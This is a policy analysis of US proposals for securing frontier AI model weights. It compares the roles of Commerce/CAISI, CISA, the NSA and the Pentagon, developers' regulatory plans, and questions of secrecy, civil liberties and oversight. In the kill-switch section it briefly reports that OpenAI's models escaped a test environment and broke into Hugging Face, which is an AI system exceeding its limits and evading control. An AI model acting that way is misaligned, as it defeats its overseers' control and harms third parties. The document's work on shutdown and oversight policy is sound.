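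Any frontier developer, large or not, would have 72 hours to tell Commerce once it had good reason to believe that someone had stolen its weights or gained unauthorised access to them. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the same reports. The Under Secretary must limit access to people who need the information, but each additional office that holds a report of a recent breach gives spies another target. The bill doesn't require Commerce to alert the FBI or the NSA, the agencies most likely to trace a foreign thief.

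Under these thresholds, a start-up that had spent billions on training but sold almost nothing would need no framework or audit, even though a foreign intelligence service might want its weights as much as any other developer's. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models would fall outside the law.

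The bill would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, including California's SB 53. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, accepts that this override is narrower than the one in the June draft, but objects that the sponsors dropped the draft's whistleblower protections. The omission matters for security because an engineer may be the first to notice that a company is ignoring its own framework. She could report a theft to Commerce confidentially, but if her employer found out, the bill wouldn't stop it from firing her.

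Industry made the opposite complaint. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements.

### Homeland Security, the NSA and the Pentagon

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would require developers to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their most powerful systems and to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Moran had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill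 switches for AI models* (2026).

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. Homeland Security would issue the shutdown orders. The department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A civilian department would therefore make the decision, with input from an intelligence official.

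A kill switch would not stop a stolen copy of the weights, so the bill depends on good security without requiring it.

The American AI Security Act gives an intelligence agency, the NSA, the largest role. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 18 September. Developers would have to let the NSA evaluate powerful models before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The NSA would check whether the models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Executive Order 14409 makes such access voluntary and focuses on cyber capabilities.

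The NSA would need outside experts to assess the chemical and biological risks. Mills describes nothing in the bill that would let the agency inspect how a developer guards its weights. The bill is therefore about testing, unlike the earlier playbook bill, which would have the NSA write advice on protecting weights.

In October, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed using Pentagon contracts instead. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would mainly cover companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that these companies would have to describe their security measures and disclose who had access to their weights. They would also have to report a theft within 72 hours and a serious weakness within seven days, and certify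 every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

Knowing who has access is a useful start, because a counterintelligence officer could compare the names with what the government knows about foreign agents. The bill makes these reports compulsory but its guidance voluntary, so a contractor might have to report that 500 people could copy its weights without having to reduce that number. The reports would also give the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, detailed information about each contractor's defences. The NSA received similar information about civilian agencies' systems after 1987, but those agencies were part of the government.

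### What the developers want

The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation in the five weeks to mid-July. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that all three wanted a single American-led body to set standards, certify that companies met them and restrict access to models it considered too dangerous. The three leaders disagreed about how much power the government should have.

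Google prefers an industry body. It proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), funded by AI companies and supervised by the government, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). Developers would self-certify to FARO before releasing a "significantly more capable" model. Established audit firms would review developers annually, at first checking mainly whether each company had followed its own process.

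An industry body could pay enough to hire specialists who would never take a government salary, and could update a standard quickly. But it would collect no intelligence of its own and would depend on money from the companies it supervised. It may find it hard to demand SL5's isolated networks and armed guards if its largest funders consider them too expensive.

Anthropic's published framework calls for a federal agency that could test models and block a dangerous release. The framework would assign some assessors to companies at random, so that a developer couldn't choose a lenient one. But it would give developers 15 days to report stolen weights, five times as long as the FRONTIER Act or the Senate bill allows. In that time a thief could move the files abroad, make more copies and start using the model.

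As in June, OpenAI's plan relies on a stronger CAISI. Microsoft proposed in 2023 that the government license the data centres that train advanced models, and such a licence could include rules on physical security. Meta rejects review before release but offers to share partly trained models with the government. If Meta means copies of the weights, the government would have to guard those as well.

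Anthropic opposes a federal override of state laws unless the federal law at least matches its own proposal, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act might not meet that condition. It would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but it would let each developer choose its own licensed verifier, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only if a catastrophic risk was imminent.

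David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's further proposals of 30 November obvious "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that smaller companies with many custom models cannot. In his essay, Amodei gives the companies' main reason for wanting a law: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

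Amodei's argument is strong on theft. Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data slow research, so a company that adopts them may lose ground to rivals that don't. A law removes that disadvantage. Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large companies, but Congress can exempt small ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, a small firm that customised models for hospitals would not need a framework, audit or verification.

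Parts of the companies' plans still serve their own interests. Google proposes that industry fund its own regulator, and OpenAI chose an agency it already works with closely. Congress should be especially suspicious of details that place little burden on developers and greatly weaken a rule, such as a long deadline for reporting a theft.

### Reaching a company that refuses

If a developer kept spare copies of its weights on poorly protected research servers and refused to move them, the Pentagon could make better security a condition of its next contract and cancel the contract if the company broke the terms. The company could also decide that the contract didn't justify the extra security work. In 2025 the Pentagon's agreements with four frontier developers were worth up to $200 million each, according to Vincent, much less than the cost of a large data centre. Contract terms don't bind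 a developer that doesn't sell to the military, or one that the military refuses to buy from. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of its May agreements, so the Senate bill might not cover one of the developers that foreign spies most want to steal from.

Commerce could require a developer to obtain an export licence before foreigners used its models, and grant one only if the weights were secure. It could try this without a new law, and in June it made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours by sending a letter. Commerce can put pressure on any developer with foreign customers or staff this way. But a company that challenged a licence condition in court would have good arguments, because Commerce had concluded that using software remotely is not an export.

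The FRONTIER Act would restrict this use of export controls. Federal officials, including the president, could limit a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. A company could sue over any other action with that "purpose or effect", which might include informal pressure from the NSA. The Commerce Department could probably still refuse a licence for a different reason, such as the risk of commercial espionage.

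If the company had promised in its framework to protect research copies, the Justice Department or a participating state attorney general could sue it for breaking the promise. The maximum fine is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year for a single continuing violation. Unlike the EU's maximum, the fine does not grow with the company's revenue, so a very rich developer might prefer to pay it. The court could also order the company to comply, and executives who ignored the order would risk punishment for contempt. A lawsuit is slower than an export letter, but the company would know which rule it had broken and could defend itself before a judge.

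In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model without waiting for a court, and the order could last until the company adopted specified "security measures". A company that received a provisional order would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one, which would last 90 days and be renewable. While the provisional order was in force, courts could hear only challenges to the law's constitutionality. Defying an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison. The AI Kill Switch Act would set twice that daily fine for defying a Homeland Security shutdown order.

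Careless storage of model weights might not by itself count as an imminent catastrophe. The Secretary of Commerce would have a stronger case if the NSA had learned that a foreign intelligence service was already inside the developer's network. But the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to show the company "all information" behind the order at the hearing, and it has no procedure for withholding classified evidence. The Secretary would have to reveal the NSA's intelligence to the developer or argue the case without it.

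## Comparing the agencies on expertise, secrecy, civil liberties and legitimacy

A Commerce official who needed the NSA's evidence to suspend a model would face the problem NIST had with Dual EC, when its staff could not judge the NSA's advice themselves. A civilian agency's own expertise therefore matters even when the NSA is willing to help.

### Expertise

The administration has published its plans for CAISI in some detail. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests 34 more posts for the centre and lists the salary of each. Apart from three support staff, the recruits would earn either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Two of the 34 would be senior "cyber offense" specialists, who know how to break into systems. The extra $16 million requested would go to testing models and publishing evaluations, with nothing set aside specifically for protecting weights.

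The NSA keeps its total number of staff secret. Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025) cites a 2024 Maryland state document that put the total at about 39,000, including military personnel. In the table below, the figures for CISA's posts and budget come from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, and those for its staff losses come from Greig (2026), *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*.

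| Agency | Posts | Budget requested for 2027 | Recent losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No separate total; 34 more requested | $27 million | Two directors in 2026 |
| NIST's cybersecurity and privacy programme | 199 | $85 million | NIST as a whole lost 17 per cent of its staff |
| CISA | 3,732, many of them vacant | $2.49 billion | Nearly 1,000 people, almost a third |
| NSA | About 39,000 in 2024 | Secret | About 2,000 people in 2025 |

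NIST's staff losses were well above the 10 per cent fall across the federal civilian workforce, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The NSA lost only about 5 per cent, but its total headcount is a poor guide to how much help it could give a developer. That headcount includes linguists, analysts and administrators, and the size of the AI Security Center is not public.

The NSA has also lost leaders. The administration fired its director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, and an acting director ran the agency until General Joshua Rudd took over in March 2026. Rudd then planned five new mission centres, including one for AI and one for cybersecurity, to start work in October, according to *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* (Francis, 2026) repeats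 a former official's remark to *The Washington Post* that the agency was "begging people to come back, especially leaders". One anonymous remark is weak evidence of a shortage, but a reorganisation on this scale is likely to distract managers just as developers need more of their attention.

CISA is trying to recruit while the White House tries to shrink it. In January lawmakers told it to keep the staff it had money for (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain 'sufficient' staffing levels*, 2026), and a DHS spending bill included $20 million for critical posts (Federal News Network, *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service*, 2026). The White House then proposed eliminating 867 posts in 2027. In September about 250 prospective hires were waiting for security clearances (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance,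 agency chief says*, 2026). Good engineers with other offers may not wait for clearance, especially for a job the next budget might abolish.

CISA's staff know how ordinary networks fail, CAISI's know the models and the companies, and the NSA's know how capable states break in. None of the three agencies runs a data centre that trains frontier models, so a competent inspector from any of them would have to learn a good deal from the engineers being inspected.

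Money could close much of the gap in defensive skills. A hundred specialists at $250,000 each would cost $25 million a year, less than the administration wants for all of CAISI. Pay rules are a harder obstacle, but Congress has relaxed them before. The special pay system that Homeland Security launched for cyber specialists in 2021 normally capped salaries at the vice-president's, then $255,800. Congress has also let the NSA pay a limited number of cyber specialists that much. CAISI's new recruits would earn far less. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its current budget of $10 million at about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

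A civilian agency could also borrow the facilities and experts it lacks. The Energy Department's laboratories have classified facilities and, as Horizon notes, do work for other agencies. NSPM-11 tells the government's personnel office to create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts. The funding would have to last for several years, though, and NIST's other work is shrinking. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the 2027 request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The programme that writes NIST's general security standards would lose $4.5 million while CAISI grew.

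However large its budget, a civilian agency would need the NSA to share intelligence to keep its knowledge of foreign spies current. It could hire some of the people who left the NSA, but what they knew about active operations would soon be out of date.

### Secrecy

Developers have a strong case for receiving secret information about threats, such as the names of compromised suppliers. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports as the second most important priority, after a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. The NSA may have to hide how it learned that a router was compromised, but it can often tell a developer to replace the router without explaining why.

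Secret intelligence can still add less than people expect. In a 2011 pilot, the NSA gave internet providers secret signatures, patterns that identify known attacks, to filter traffic to defence contractors. An early review found that the signatures caught little that the contractors could not already detect. A single warning that an engineer had been recruited as a spy might help an AI developer far more, so the pilot doesn't establish how much developers would gain from secret intelligence.

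Test results need a different kind of secrecy. An inspector's list of the weaknesses in a company's defences is the weight-security equivalent of the evaluations that CAISI stopped publishing. Outsiders should not see the list until the weaknesses are fixed, but the company's engineers need it to fix them, and most have no security clearance. Ordinary confidentiality rules would therefore usually suit the list better than classification.

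The case for secrecy is weakest for the rules themselves. Builders, chip suppliers and programmers all have to follow a standard for protecting weights, and most of them could not read a classified one. The SL5 draft relies mainly on public government specifications, which shows how much a standard can cover without secret material. The requirements could stay public, with a short secret annex describing the attacks a developer should expect.

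A civilian agency can hold that annex. Under the government's classification rules, employees of any department may read secret material if they have the right clearance, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and need the information for their work. The department also needs approved rooms and computers. But the agency that supplied the intelligence can often forbid the recipient to pass it on without permission, so the NSA could still control what a civilian regulator may tell a developer. A law could require prompt sharing and set a deadline for settling disputes.

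The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a civilian body that licenses commercial nuclear plants, already combines public rules with protected details about threats. Its regulations describe the kind of attack that a plant must be able to defeat, called the "design basis threat", which includes armed attackers, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps details such as the attackers' numbers and weapons in protected documents. Some of these are classified, and others contain "Safeguards Information", a legal category for unclassified security details that only vetted people who need them may see.

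The commission's cleared staff consult the intelligence agencies about threats, but the commission writes the rule and inspects the plants. A 2005 law required it to stage a mock attack at each plant at least every three years and to report the results to Congress in classified and public versions. Critics could still contest the rule publicly despite the secrecy. Before the commission revised the design basis threat in 2007, they asked it to require defences against attacks from the air. When it refused, they sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009.

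A regulator could treat model weights the same way. A public rule would require developers to withstand skilled hackers with help from a recruited employee, and a protected document would describe the hackers' current methods. But the NRC's regulations do not require a plant's owner to protect it against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. The owner may leave that job to the armed forces. Developers would have to withstand this kind of opponent to meet SL4 or SL5, so the nuclear regime shows that a civilian regulator can handle secrets, but not that it can judge a defence against states.

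Such a regime also needs enough staff. In October 2026, GAO found that staff cuts had reduced oversight of nuclear material security at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), according to *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026). The NNSA is part of the Energy Department and does not regulate commercial plants, but a regulator of AI developers would be just as exposed to cuts.

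### Civil liberties

The NSA has little power to enter an American company uninvited. Its director's authority as national manager does not cover the servers where a developer trains a commercial model, and Executive Order 14409 did not change that.

Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence since 1981, also limits what intelligence agencies may collect about "United States persons", a term that includes American citizens, permanent residents and most American companies. Agencies may collect this information only for listed purposes and under procedures the Attorney General has approved. The order generally bars agencies other than the FBI from searching property in the United States without consent. Agencies normally also need a court order to monitor an American's communications for intelligence purposes.

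The order does let intelligence agencies lend equipment and experts to other departments, though the lending agency's general counsel must approve each loan of experts. NSA specialists could therefore help a civilian inspector examine a data centre without the NSA having any authority over the company. The NSA needs the company's consent to help it directly.

An AI company can consent to a search of its own building, but it cannot always consent for its customers. The Stored Communications Act restricts what companies that carry or store the public's messages may voluntarily give the government. These companies may disclose messages with a user's consent, in some emergencies, or where necessary to protect their own property. An AI company could argue that preventing the theft of its weights falls under the property exception. The Act dates from 1986, and it is not settled how far it covers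 conversations with a chatbot.

#### Vetting staff

The answers engineers give in a government background check help investigators identify people who could be blackmailed, and a spy who obtained those answers could use them the same way. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people, and officials linked the theft to China. If hackers stole the records of everyone with access to a frontier model's weights, they would have a list of the people most worth recruiting.

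The checks can also be unfair. If an agency uses secret evidence to warn a company about an engineer, the company may move or dismiss her without telling her what the evidence is. Courts rarely review the merits of a decision to refuse a security clearance. An engineer on a temporary visa is in an even weaker position because she is not a United States person under Executive Order 12333.

Nuclear plants again offer a useful model. Their workers undergo psychological assessments and FBI record checks, which the plants obtain through the NRC. Under NRC regulations, a worker who is refused access to sensitive areas can learn the reasons and get an independent review of the decision. A rule for AI developers could offer the same protection, except perhaps where revealing the reasons would expose an intelligence source. It could also limit the most intrusive checks to the few people with direct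 access to weights.

#### Monitoring networks and users' data

An agency could place its own sensors on a developer's network, or give the developer signatures to use on the developer's own sensors. In the 2011 pilot the internet providers did the filtering, so the NSA did not have to watch the contractors' traffic itself. The same arrangement would let a developer use the agency's secret knowledge without sharing its customers' messages. If hackers have already got in, federal wiretap law lets the computer's owner authorise investigators to intercept the intruders' communications, as long as they do not capture anyone else's.

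Separating an intruder's data from everyone else's can be difficult. When a customer uses a model, the server's memory holds both the weights and the conversation. An inspector can check encryption settings, access lists and limits on outgoing data without reading any messages, but an investigator looking for a hidden intruder may need a copy of the server's memory, which could contain fragments of thousands of conversations.

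The NSA would have more reason than most agencies to want such fragments, because part of its job is to read foreigners' communications. It has obtained foreigners' messages from American companies under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A developer's foreign customers might reasonably fear that security visits would give the NSA another way to get their messages. CISA or CAISI would have less reason to want the conversations, but either could pass them to the NSA or the FBI unless the law forbade it.

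Supporters of a role for the NSA can reply that a contract would limit these risks. The contract could list the servers officials may examine and require the officials to work on site with a company employee present. It could ban use of the data for intelligence or prosecution, set a date for deleting it, and give the company a log of everything the officials opened. An auditor with a security clearance could check the log. These terms would protect users well during a planned inspection, which rarely requires anyone to read users' messages.

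Contract terms would work less well in an emergency, when a company may agree to almost anything to get help. A contract also cannot override the law, and Executive Order 12333 requires intelligence agencies to report certain possible federal crimes to the Attorney General. Defense Department procedures from 2016 let its intelligence agencies keep voluntarily supplied information about Americans for up to five years while they decide whether they may retain it permanently. Any stricter limit would have to be written into the contract. Even then, users would not be parties to the agreement and would probably never learn of a breach. Congress could make the main limits binding on every agency and require a public count of how often officials saw users' data.

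### Legitimacy

A civilian agency usually has to make binding rules in public. If Congress gave the Commerce Department power over weight security, the Administrative Procedure Act would generally require it to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain its decision. NIST already invites comments on most of its voluntary guidelines. The NSA could try to use the Act's exemption for "military or foreign affairs" functions. Hickok contrasts the secrecy of the NSA's benchmark with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where outsiders can find out how the government reaches its decisions.

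Freedom of information law applies to both kinds of agency but reveals much less about the NSA. The law exempts classified information, and the National Security Agency Act of 1959 separately lets the NSA withhold information about its organisation, activities and even the size of its staff. NIST has no such general protection, though Daniel Bernstein had to sue to get its records on post-quantum cryptography. Freedom of information law also exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, so a civilian agency could publish its correspondence about a standard without publishing the layout of a developer's network.

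Courts can overturn an agency's rule if it exceeds the agency's powers or lacks a reasonable explanation. This helps companies that have to follow the rule, but does little for users who do not know whether an agency has read their messages. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to surveillance under Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted, or would soon intercept, their communications. A judge can examine classified evidence privately, but the other side may then be unable to respond to it.

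Congress can oversee the NSA's secret work. By law, intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. Members of those committees can ask about an ongoing operation against a developer, while the committees that oversee NIST might never hear of it. But the intelligence committees' members usually cannot tell the public what they learn, so developers and voters have to trust that they asked the right questions.

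The NSA also has a Senate-confirmed inspector general, whose staff can investigate classified programmes. Inspectors general rely on employees to report problems. In August 2026 a watchdog found that the NSA's non-disclosure agreements did not comply with whistleblower law, according to *Watchdog* (Wagner, 2026). The agency routinely failed to tell employees about their rights. These failures weaken oversight by the inspector general, which matters most where outsiders cannot see the work.

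#### Capture by industry

A civilian regulator can be open and still depend on the companies it regulates. CAISI relies on developers for access to their unreleased models, and its specialists may hope to work for those developers later. Secrecy can make this problem worse, as the NRC's experience shows. In 2006 GAO reported that the commission had dropped some weapons from its staff's proposed design basis threat after the nuclear industry objected. GAO thought this made it look as if the commission had based the threat on what the industry considered reasonable to defend against, rather than on what terrorists might do. The public could not judge the dispute because the details were secret.

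The NSA could be captured too. General Paul Nakasone, the director who announced its AI Security Center, retired in early 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. His experience may well improve the company's security, and nothing suggests that he favoured OpenAI while in office. The NSA also wants the developers' models and voluntary cooperation, which gives its officials reason to avoid quarrelling with them over expensive security measures.

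#### Control by the White House

CAISI has little protection from the president. In April 2026 the administration appointed a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also run the centre. The Associated Press reported in November that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and money. Both could happen, but more money would not help outsiders trust a finding that the White House had edited.

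The NSA is no safer from political pressure. Haugh lost his job after the far-right activist Laura Loomer campaigned against him, and the agency's general counsel, April Falcon Doss, left after Loomer called for her removal, according to Nextgov/FCW. The general counsel would help decide whether the NSA may lend its experts to another agency. Fixed terms don't guarantee a commission's independence either, since Trump dismissed the nuclear commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, before his term ended.

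Congress can make interference harder to hide. It could require a regulator to publish its rules and notify lawmakers when the president overrules one, as the Computer Security Act did in 1987. It can also ask GAO to investigate, as several Democrats did in August over CISA's staff cuts. GAO was still deciding whether to take up the request when Greig reported it. Such an inquiry usually comes after the damage, but it can give Congress evidence that an agency would not volunteer.

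Dividing the work among agencies also offers some protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch his mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. The centres have secure facilities, and restrictions on their outside work would keep them from depending on developers' money.

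That proposal is about testing, but the same centres could inspect how developers protect weights. They would need to add experts in physical security and staff vetting. Their independence would be limited, because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them. A centre could more easily criticise the NSA's advice if a civilian agency hired it and received its report directly.
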